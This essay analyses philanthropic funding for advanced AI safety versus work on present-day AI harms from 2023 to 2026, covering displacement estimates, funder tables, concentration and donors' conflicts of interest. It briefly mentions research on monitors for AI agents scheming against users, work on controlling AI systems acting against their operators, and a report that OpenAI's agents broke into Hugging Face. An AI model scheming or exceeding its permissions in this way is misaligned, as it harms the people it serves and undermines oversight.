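American private foundations report their grants to the IRS every year on Form 990-PF. ProPublica provides free data from filings processed since 2012, on pages such as *Charles A Dana Fdn Inc*, and some foundations also publish their own databases, such as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants*. A researcher could use these records to compare what foundations spent on present-day harms before and after 2023.

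Simply comparing the two periods would mislead, because spending on technology was growing anyway. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which mostly supports beneficial uses of AI and data, gave $66.4 million in 2023, according to its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), and $75.8 million in 2025, a rise of 14 percent. A better test would compare each foundation's grants for present-day harms with its other technology grants, such as those for rural broadband or open-source software. The other grants would show roughly how much funding for present-day harms would have grown without any change specific to AI.

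But something did happen to AI. ChatGPT made its harms a more urgent subject, and broadband grants cannot capture that. One solution is to separate foundations that began funding advanced AI safety after 2023 from those that did not. Suppose their average yearly grants, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

| Foundations | Purpose of grants | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
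| Began funding advanced AI safety | Present-day harms | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Began funding advanced AI safety | Other technology | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Began funding advanced AI safety | Advanced AI safety | 0 | 15 | – |
| Did not | Present-day harms | 20 | 36 | 80% |
| Did not | Other technology | 50 | 60 | 20% |

At the foundations that began funding safety, grants for present-day harms would have grown from 20 million to 24 million (20 × 1.2) if they had kept pace with the foundations' other technology grants. They actually reached 30 million, which is 6 million more. The displacement rate would be −6/15, or −0.4, which looks like crowding in.

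The answer changes when foundations that did not fund safety are included as a comparison. Their other technology grants also grew by 20 percent, but their grants for present-day harms grew by 80 percent. The AI boom thus multiplied grants for present-day harms by an extra 1.8/1.2 = 1.5. With the same boost, the first set of foundations would have given 20 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 36 million dollars for present-day harms. They gave 6 million less than that, so the displacement rate is 6/15 = 0.4, meaning that each extra dollar for safety reduced funding for present-day harms by 40 cents.

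This result depends on the two sets of foundations being alike in other ways. A board that took up advanced AI safety in 2024 may already have been about to cut its funding for work on discrimination, in which case the true rate would be lower than 0.4. Checking whether the two sets had similar funding trends from 2017 to 2022 would help, although it could not rule out a change in priorities in 2023.

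Foundations also react to each other. Suppose foundations gave 4 of the 36 million because they saw others leaving. Without any safety money, each set would have given 32 million, or 64 million in all. They actually gave 66 million, so their combined displacement rate is −2/15, or about −0.13. The same table is thus compatible with both harm to some grantees and a small gain for the field.

Classifying the grants would take a lot of work. Ford's grants for the Algorithmic Justice League have gone to four different organisations: YarnLabs, the New Venture Fund, Code for Science and Society, and Allied Media Projects. A computer search of recipients' names would miss all of them. It could also count money twice when a project changes sponsors. Relabelling would also inflate the later figures if, for example, a privacy group received the same grant in 2021 and 2025 but had started calling its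 work "AI accountability". The people sorting the grants should read the descriptions without knowing the year or the foundation.

With so few foundations, one foundation's decision could produce the whole effect. A shortfall of 6 million a year for three years totals 18 million, which a single large grant could cover. The researcher would have to repeat the calculation with each foundation left out in turn. They would also have to count money in the year it is paid, because a five-year grant counted in full when awarded would appear as a sudden jump. Filings also arrive late, so complete figures for 2026 will not be available until at least 2027.

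If few or none of the older foundations took up advanced AI safety, competition within their budgets can hardly have been important. The filings would still not cover people who first gave to AI causes in 2023, many of whom give as individuals or through donor-advised funds, which do not disclose which donor paid for which grant. Only interviews or surveys could show what else those donors had considered funding.

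## 2025 and 2026: How much each agenda receives and from how few donors

Funders gave about $566 million to advanced AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, according to figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026. (Manifund runs a website where donors can fund AI safety projects directly.) Humanity AI, the main coalition of foundations concerned with AI's effects on workers, artists and students, plans to spend $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year on average. The 2026 safety total is more than 18 times that average, but the two are not directly comparable, because the safety total includes grants that recipients will spend over several years and Humanity AI's budget includes money for the arts and education.

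### Who pays for advanced AI safety

The table gives Manifund's figures in millions of dollars. They leave out governments and most company money.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that mainly spends Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
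| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also supports animal welfare | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish fund with more than a dozen donors | Not stated | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund for Jaan Tallinn's gifts and, since 2026, some of Moskovitz's | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors choose grants together, launched in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent projects | 15 | 40 |
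| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund backed by the German investor Jan Beckers | Not stated | 10 |
| Manifund | Online funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

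Coefficient's figures differ from Manifund's. Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks in general. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the same amount covers only AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and another $150 million or more has gone to biosecurity. By this count, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks generally. Technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Any of the three figures for 2025 is defensible, but a comparison over time has to use the same one throughout.

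Astralis had raised or arranged a little over $60 million by August 2026. Several other figures for 2026 are targets. Longview once said in its hiring materials that it aimed to move $200 million, but it has since taken that page down. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, including its work on animal welfare and democracy. These targets may not be met. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and Manifund thinks the money never appeared.

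Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025. Coefficient is also giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. These two grants account for roughly $138 million of Coefficient's 2026 total, but if Redwood and Epoch spend the money evenly, it comes to about $58 million a year.

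In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. But in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It did this partly by simplifying approvals, so that a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. Faster decisions help new laboratories hire people, but the simpler process leaves fewer colleagues to notice a mistake. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams, which means each has an average of about $23 million to commit in a year.

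### Open Philanthropy's new name and new donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Many outsiders had thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. The organization chose the new name to signal that it wanted to work with other donors too.

Besides changing its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it would turn its programme areas into funds that other donors could contribute to. Donors who prefer to make their own decisions can ask for a list of suggested grants, which Coefficient thinks is especially useful in fields that need a wider range of funders. Its team for working with donors grew from two people to ten in 2025.

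Coefficient directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of that, or roughly a fifth, up from more than $100 million in 2024. Their share of the AI money may have been much smaller, because Coefficient's best-known joint funds are for other problems. Twelve donors committed $125 million to a fund for reducing lead poisoning, and a $120 million fund supports economic growth and scientific progress.

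Moskovitz and Tuna can afford to continue. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures. AI grants of $1 billion a year would be less than 5 percent of that total. The larger risk is that the couple will change their minds, as they did about several kinds of work in 2024.

Coefficient is also expanding because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of that money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

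### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was for years the field's main alternative to Open Philanthropy. It has organised about $216 million in gifts since 2019. Tallinn relies on about a dozen part-time "recommenders" rather than a permanent staff of grantmakers, and combines their opinions using software called the S-Process.

Each recommender estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender. Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. She gives 10 points to a laboratory's first $100,000, 4 points to its second, and 6 points to a legal project's first $100,000. The first $100,000 goes to the laboratory and the second to the legal project, because 6 is more than 4. If another recommender had already funded the laboratory's first $100,000,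 she would start with the legal project. Recommenders can therefore take account of each other's choices without agreeing. Lightcone Commons uses a similar process for several funders at once, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He thinks participants could game it somewhat, but that others would notice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About 28 percent of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. For example, MIRI's $1.6 million included $1.4 million in matching pledges. The fund hopes matching will encourage other donors and make its grantees more independent. Manifund counts the whole round as AI safety money, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts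 AI's share at about 86 percent.

In 2026 Moskovitz became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had previously relied on Tallinn. The fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round, more than twice the top of its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. This made the fund less dependent on Tallinn, but because Moskovitz was already the largest donor in the field, it also slightly increased the field's dependence on him.

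Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the larger round, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delay, and that some applications had failed even though evaluators recommended them. He consulted nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants. The organisations had no power to decide, but three of the four named publicly (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received recommendations from the fund in 2025. With so few funders in the field, an organisation may easily end up advising on grants to its competitors.

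### How concentrated the funding is

On Manifund's figures, the concentration index (the sum of the donors' squared shares) was 0.54 in 2025. Coefficient's 72 percent share (409/566) contributed 0.522, Longview's 11 percent contributed 0.011, and all the others together contributed 0.008. In 2026 the index is expected to fall to 0.33 because Coefficient's expected share drops to 54 percent, which contributes 0.292. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the rest 0.008.

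The next table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions. Its last column gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index.

| Assumption | Largest share | Index | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
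| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million and Longview $60 million | 63% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 2026, by donor, if all of Coefficient's AI money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 2026, by donor, if a fifth of it comes from many other people | 45% | 0.24 | 4.2 |

The fourth row replaces two uncertain targets with smaller amounts: the more than $130 million in grants that the OpenAI Foundation said in June it was finalising, and the $60 million that Longview gave in 2025. With these amounts, Coefficient would still supply nearly two-thirds of the total.

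The last two rows group the money by donor instead of by grantmaker. They combine Moskovitz's $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the roughly $5 million he planned to put into Lightcone Commons' first round, with the money he and Tuna give through Coefficient. This raises the index only from 0.33 to 0.35, because $34 million is small next to $1 billion. The index depends much more on the share of Coefficient's AI money that comes from other donors, which Coefficient does not publish.

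Some money appears in the totals twice. Coefficient has given BlueDot $25.6 million, so part of BlueDot's grantmaking may already be in Coefficient's row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a joint call with Macroscopic for projects worth around $10 million, and both funders may count that money. Even if all of these amounts were counted twice, the duplication would be less than 2 percent of the 2026 total, so it hardly affects the index.

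The field's dependence on Coefficient has fallen in relative terms, but replacing its funding would take more money than before. If Coefficient had stopped funding the field in 2025, the other funders would have had to increase their giving by 260 percent, or $409 million, to replace it. In 2026 they would need an increase of about 117 percent, or $1 billion.

An index for the whole field is also a poor guide to any one grantee's funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and says that diverse funding will help it survive changes in the funding environment. But a single Coefficient grant provided $28,675,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. If the total was $30 million, that grant was about 95 percent of it, and the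 other four supporters alone could not have kept FAR.AI near its planned size.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI to give people more say over a technology that a few companies control. They were Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Siegel. Each agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas:

- democracy
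- education
- humanities and culture
- labour and the economy
- security, which includes the safety of driverless cars and automated decisions about credit

According to the MacArthur Foundation, members coordinate their own grants and also contribute to a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

Several of the ten foundations had clearly spent money on these subjects before, so the $500 million cannot all be new money. Six of the ten belonged to the group that announced $200 million in 2023, most of which they had probably given or promised already. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the sum as a commitment, and MacArthur's announcement refers to "new investments". Neither gives each foundation's contribution or earlier spending.

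If the ten foundations had already been spending $60 million a year on these subjects, they would have spent $300 million over five years anyway, and only $200 million of the $500 million would be additional. If they had been spending $20 million a year, $400 million would be additional. The pooled fund is more likely to be new money, although a foundation could pay into it by cutting grants it would have made itself.

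In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants to projects led by the people AI affects, such as workers, teachers and artists. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years, so the call could fund between ten large projects and about 130 small ones. Where possible, recipients get the money upfront, which helps small groups without reserves hire someone.

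Much of the work eligible under Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* concerns present-day harms. The call gives the example of a workers' coalition challenging workplace AI surveillance, and audits of AI systems and tests that focus on overlooked communities also qualify. But the call covers only education, labour and culture, not security or democracy, so a campaign against discriminatory lending would have to fit one of those three subjects. The call also excludes projects that are mainly research, unless they advance community leadership and action. An institute such as DAIR could apply with a community partner, but probably not for a purely technical study of bias.

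Humanity AI's funding is almost certainly less concentrated than funding for advanced AI safety. If its ten founders contributed equally, the index would be 0.10. If one gave half the money and the other nine split the rest equally, it would be 0.28, below Manifund's 0.33 for advanced AI safety in 2026.

Humanity AI is also much smaller than Coefficient. If recipients spread Coefficient's 2026 commitments over three years, they would spend about $333 million a year, more than three times Humanity AI's annual average.

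### Why there is no total for work on present-day harms

By Manifund's count, one grantmaker, Coefficient, accounts for more than half of the money expected for advanced AI safety in 2026. Work on present-day harms has no equivalent funder. Its money comes from many general-purpose foundations, which may list a grant about AI under civil rights, labour, journalism or democracy, so the total is much harder to count.

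Some large AI funding announcements are not for safety work. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. This averages about $67 million a year, two-thirds of Humanity AI's average. The tools may help people in serious difficulty, but building them is different from checking whether they discriminate.

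Government and company spending is hard to classify in both fields. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others. DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer American universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Some of this research could serve both agendas.

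In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The gift may cost Nvidia much less than that, because it sets the price of its own products. Laboratories also cannot pay salaries with computing power. Manifund's table leaves out this gift, along with what companies spend on their own safety and ethics staff and what regulators spend from general enforcement budgets on investigating discrimination.

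On the available evidence, philanthropic donors gave much more to advanced AI safety than to work on present-day harms in 2026. The ratio is unknown, and a precise figure would mostly reflect what the analyst chose to count.

### Funders that support both agendas

In April 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) publicised $10 million in exploratory grants for the security of emerging technologies, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The recipients included the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and RAND, which Open Philanthropy had funded to work on advanced AI. The announcement does not give the amount or purpose of either grant. Of Hewlett's two main awards, one supports a laboratory at Stanford's Hoover Institution that tries to anticipate technological surprises, and the other pays for work at Vanderbilt University on defences against deepfakes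 and similar deception.

Deepfakes already harm people, but Hewlett treated them as a national security problem. AI Now and RAND may therefore have received money for related work, despite their different reputations. They may also have competed for shares of a fixed $10 million, though both may have gained if Hewlett had not funded this area before.

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation also gives to both sides. It helped found Humanity AI, and it backs the AI Safety Fund along with AI companies, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees that share more than $5 million. Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users, and the California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect biological threats. The fund had also asked for proposals on synthetic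 content, which includes the deepfakes that worry Hewlett.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried more deliberately to bring the two agendas together. In 2024 it created a Fairness Track, with its own recommenders, alongside a Freedom Track. Its *S-Process Tracks* defines a fair society as one where arbitrary facts about people do not determine their chances in life if this can be avoided. The fund worried that a single group seeking consensus would neglect values that people associate with the political left or right. It also argues that fairness helps reduce future risks from AI, so it does not regard the track as a concession to a rival cause.

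The three Fairness Track recommenders in 2025 recommended $1.8 million, or 5 percent of the round. The fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. It had expected the same range for the Freedom Track, where recommendations totaled $14 million. The Fairness Track recommenders were Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár had studied the divide between AI ethics and AI safety papers.

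The Fairness Track's largest contributions were as follows:

| Recipient | From the Fairness Track | Total from the round |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $318,000 | $756,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell University | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| FAR.AI | $170,000 | $919,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $154,000 | $311,000 |

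All five awards were for general support. Wang's laboratory, the closest of the five to AI ethics, received $170,000, about 0.5 percent of the whole round. More than a third of the Fairness Track's money went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR.AI and the Oxford Martin initiative, all of which already had other support within advanced AI safety.

Without the track, the AI & Democracy Foundation and Wang's laboratory might have received no money from the round, because they got nothing from the other recommenders. According to the fund's announcement, applicants who chose the fairness label, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million, or 42 percent of the round. An analyst could therefore report that the fund gave either 5 percent or 42 percent of its money to fairness, although only a small part clearly went to work on present-day harms.

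In 2026 the Fairness Track grew to $8.02 million, about 13 percent of the main round. Shapira, one of that year's recommenders, wrote in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the track was meant to resist monopolies in AI and give more power to people outside rich countries. The track could therefore fund both groups that challenge harmful systems already in use and research on who will control much more capable ones.

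## 2025 and 2026: Money from AI company shares and the dispute over donors' interests

The two best-known donors to advanced AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, first became rich from Facebook and Skype. Grantmakers expect much of the next money to come from shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sold shares to the public. Stan points out that this figure is a projection rather than a commitment. It also covers giving to every cause, so neither near-term nor long-term AI safety work is guaranteed a particular share.

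### How company shares become grants

A founder or employee usually begins by promising to give away some shares. She later transfers them to a foundation, donor-advised fund or similar vehicle, which sells them and makes grants with the proceeds. American donors have a tax advantage if they give the shares instead of selling them first. An employee who sells shares that have risen from $1 to $97 owes tax on the gain, but if she gives them to a charity, the charity can normally sell them without paying that tax.

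Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there are few buyers and the company can often block a sale. A stock market listing removes most of this difficulty, though founders and staff usually have to wait some months before selling. A very large holder may also push the price down by selling quickly, as Vitalik Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency showed. It can therefore take years after shares make the news for the money to reach safety researchers.

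### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent of the business. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board. Elon Musk's lawsuit failed to undo the restructuring. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Olson's estimate looks out of date, because by November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that valuation the stake would be worth $325 billion.

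Neither figure is money that the foundation can spend on grants today. The following table shows how much smaller the sums become as they get closer to a grantee's bank account:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the stake on paper | $130 billion or more |
| Promised for health research and "AI resilience" | $25 billion |
| Planned for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion |
| Announced by late September 2026 | $815 million |
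| Grant agreements approved by then | More than $750 million |
| Paid out by then | Nearly $200 million |

The foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the $25 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Manifund cites Inside Philanthropy for the last three figures, which cover all of the foundation's programmes, not just AI safety. The foundation counts a grant towards its $1 billion goal when it approves the agreement, so about halfway through the year it had reached three quarters of the goal while paying out roughly a fifth of that amount.

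Even the full $1 billion would be less than 1 percent of the stake's lower valuation. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first round of grants was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The OpenAI Foundation has reasonable grounds for starting slowly, because it is new, its stake is in a private company, and hurried grants can go badly, as the FTX Future Fund's did. Those grounds will be less convincing once OpenAI's shares are publicly traded.

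### Anthropic's listing, fund and pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion to spend on its business, and the price closed at $97.17 that day. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* values the company at about $1.75 trillion at the close, including shares that staff have a right to receive later. The Paypers counts only shares already issued and puts the value at about $1.3 trillion. The listing matters for charity because people who had promised to give away shares now have a market in which to sell them.

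A month before the listing, Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which still needed stockholders' approval. At the closing price, those shares would be worth between $65 billion and $90 billion, depending on which shares are counted. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund could receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, and its board could refuse to give the additional shares.

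The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Together they own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, as The Korea Times reports in *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Eighty percent of that stake is about $120 billion, more than the Public Benefit Fund.

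Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Early staff had a more generous match of three company shares for every one they pledged. An employee who pledged 1,000 shares on those terms would direct 4,000 to charity, worth about $389,000 at the first day's closing price.

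Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will serve public purposes. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the founders for about 8, so staff pledges and the company's matching presumably make up most of the remaining 7. That share would be worth around $100 billion at the offer price. This money gets less attention than the fund, but it may reach independent organisations sooner, because thousands of employees can each choose a charity without waiting for a board to agree on a strategy.

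The Public Benefit Fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic, which makes it less independent than the word "fund" suggests. An LLC can give to charities or send money directly to groups of people, and it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year, as private foundations do. Anthropic had promised more detail on who would govern the fund. If Anthropic's executives choose the grantees, the fund will be closer to a very large corporate giving programme than to an independent foundation such as Ford or MacArthur.

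### Which agenda gets the money

Much of the money that the two companies and the OpenAI Foundation have described so far is for neither agenda:

| Programme | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million in its first set of grants | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| OpenAI Foundation, life sciences | Not stated separately | Using AI to find treatments and cures |
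| People-First AI Fund (OpenAI Foundation) | $100 million in two rounds | Community groups, mostly to explore uses of AI |
| Anthropic, labour market | $200 million | Studying and addressing AI's effects on workers |
| Anthropic, wellbeing | $5 million | Independent research on how AI affects its users |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of shares | Undecided; effects on workers are one possibility |

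The AI resilience programme combines both agendas, since it covers preventing an AI-designed pandemic, which belongs to advanced AI safety, and studying how chatbots affect teenagers, which is work on present-day harms. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not tell how the money is divided between the two agendas. The foundation has decided to develop its work on jobs as a separate programme, which should make those grants easier to count.

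The People-First AI Fund is the easiest to misclassify, because it gives money to small groups that help poor people, tenants and local artists. It grew out of advice from a panel that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. According to Fortune (2026), the panel told OpenAI to give its non-profit more resources and to consult communities about how AI affects them. The first round of awards, in December 2025, went to more than 200 organisations for purposes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity. The foundation later added a grant to train local journalists to use AI, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

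OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients for the second round, or about $307,000 each on average. A legal aid office in California is testing AI tools for taking on new clients, and a jazz workshop in Nashville plans to make its concert archive searchable. JustFix, a New York group, is exploring AI tools that help tenants understand their rent records and respond to eviction.

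The programme's main purpose is to help non-profits use AI, so counting its $100 million as funding for work on present-day harms would make that field look much richer than it is. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's product or none, so a tenants' group could still spend the money on challenging a landlord's screening software.

AI fortunes may also benefit causes that have nothing to do with AI. On 30 November 2026 Coefficient and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to programmes that GiveWell recommends, bringing the total to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that they expect much more philanthropic money from Good Ventures and others in the coming years, and want to save lives now while it costs less. He does not say how much of that money will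 come from AI shares. Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to Olson, so malaria charities and animal welfare groups may compete with both AI agendas for their donations.

### Do funds this large weaken the tradeoff?

An organisation that audits hiring software loses no funding if a new fund gives model safety $250 million that would otherwise have stayed in company shares. If the fund also gives $50 million to research on jobs, both agendas gain.

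However, each fund's board still has to divide its budget. Suppose one board later moves $30 million from jobs to model safety. The displacement rate for that decision is 1, although research on jobs still has $20 million more than it had before the fund existed. One board now makes a tradeoff that was previously made across the whole field. If such funds come to supply most of the money, a few directors could decide how much the field spends on each kind of harm, and applicants they reject would have few comparable funders to try.

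The older foundations might also respond by moving their money to other problems. A trustee at Ford could reasonably ask why the foundation should pay for research on AI and employment when Anthropic has set aside $200 million for it. If several foundations withdrew, this crowding out would leave researchers more dependent on the companies they study.

Some groups won't take the companies' money. Timnit Gebru set up DAIR to get away from a technology company's control, and an organisation that sues AI developers could hardly rely on one of them for funding. A $90 billion fund doesn't help such groups, and they would be worse off if the older foundations left. So the new wealth probably weakens the tradeoff for research on jobs, young people and model safety, where the companies have shown an interest, but it does much less for campaigns and lawsuits against AI companies.

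### What happens if the shares fall

The value of a fund that holds shares in one company depends on that company's share price. In early October 2026, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, which would have made the Public Benefit Fund's 5 percent stake worth $100 billion. After technology shares fell on 5 November, some considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion, which would have made the stake worth $55 billion. A Truist study of 32 of the largest stock market listings ever found that more than half lost at least 50 percent at some point in their first year of trading, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

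Consider an invented fund with $10 billion that gives away 5 percent of its assets each year. The company's shares then lose 80 percent of their value, and the fund's other investments stay the same:

| Part of the fund in the company's shares | Fund after the fall | Yearly grants before | Yearly grants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $2 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Half | $6 billion | $500 million | $300 million |
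| One tenth | $9.2 billion | $500 million | $460 million |

Grants already promised make the problem worse. Suppose the first fund owned 100 million shares at $100 each and had promised grantees $400 million a year for three years. At that price, it could cover those grants by selling 12 million shares. At $20 a share, it would have to sell 60 million, more than half of its shares, leaving much less for new applicants.

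A watchdog with a budget of $4 million a year might get $3 million of it from this fund. If the company lost 80 percent of its value and the fund cut its grants in line with its assets, the watchdog would receive only $600,000 from the fund and lose 60 percent of its income. Its staff may have spent the year documenting faults in the company's models. A single report is unlikely to cause such a fall, but a serious accident might, and outside investigators would then run short of money just when the public needed them. The watchdog therefore has a financial interest in the company's success, even if nobody at the fund threatens it.

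Stan similarly warns that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood relies on Coefficient for funding. The example supports a weaker claim, because Coefficient's money has come mainly from a Facebook fortune and would survive a crash in AI shares, though Meta's shares might fall too. The warning applies better to organisations that expand now because they expect gifts from Anthropic's staff.

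Funds can reduce the danger by selling shares gradually, buying other investments and paying multi-year grants upfront. The OpenAI Foundation cannot easily do this until OpenAI goes public, which The Paypers expects in 2027 at the earliest.

### Donors' stakes and the safeguards

A donor who owns part of an AI company may gain from the policies that his grantees recommend. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) reports that the round raised $124 million and valued the company at $623 million. Tallinn has never disclosed the size of his stake, but he told Estonian journalists that later rounds had diluted it considerably. Anthropic's value has risen more than 2,000-fold since then, so even a small remaining stake could be worth more than everything the Survival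 and Flourishing Fund has given away.

There is some evidence that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic does not determine what he funds. He wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and compulsory certification of data centres, and several of these would cost Anthropic money or slow it down. A critic could reply that such rules would hurt weaker competitors more. Disclosing the stake would let readers of a policy paper judge for themselves, though it would not settle the argument.

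Moskovitz has gone further and moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he can no longer profit personally if a grantee's proposal helps the company. His philanthropy still has a financial interest in Anthropic, because the vehicle will have more to give away if the shares rise. The move therefore addresses the charge that he funds AI policy work for profit, but not the worry that a grantmaker might go easy on a company whose success pays for its other grants.

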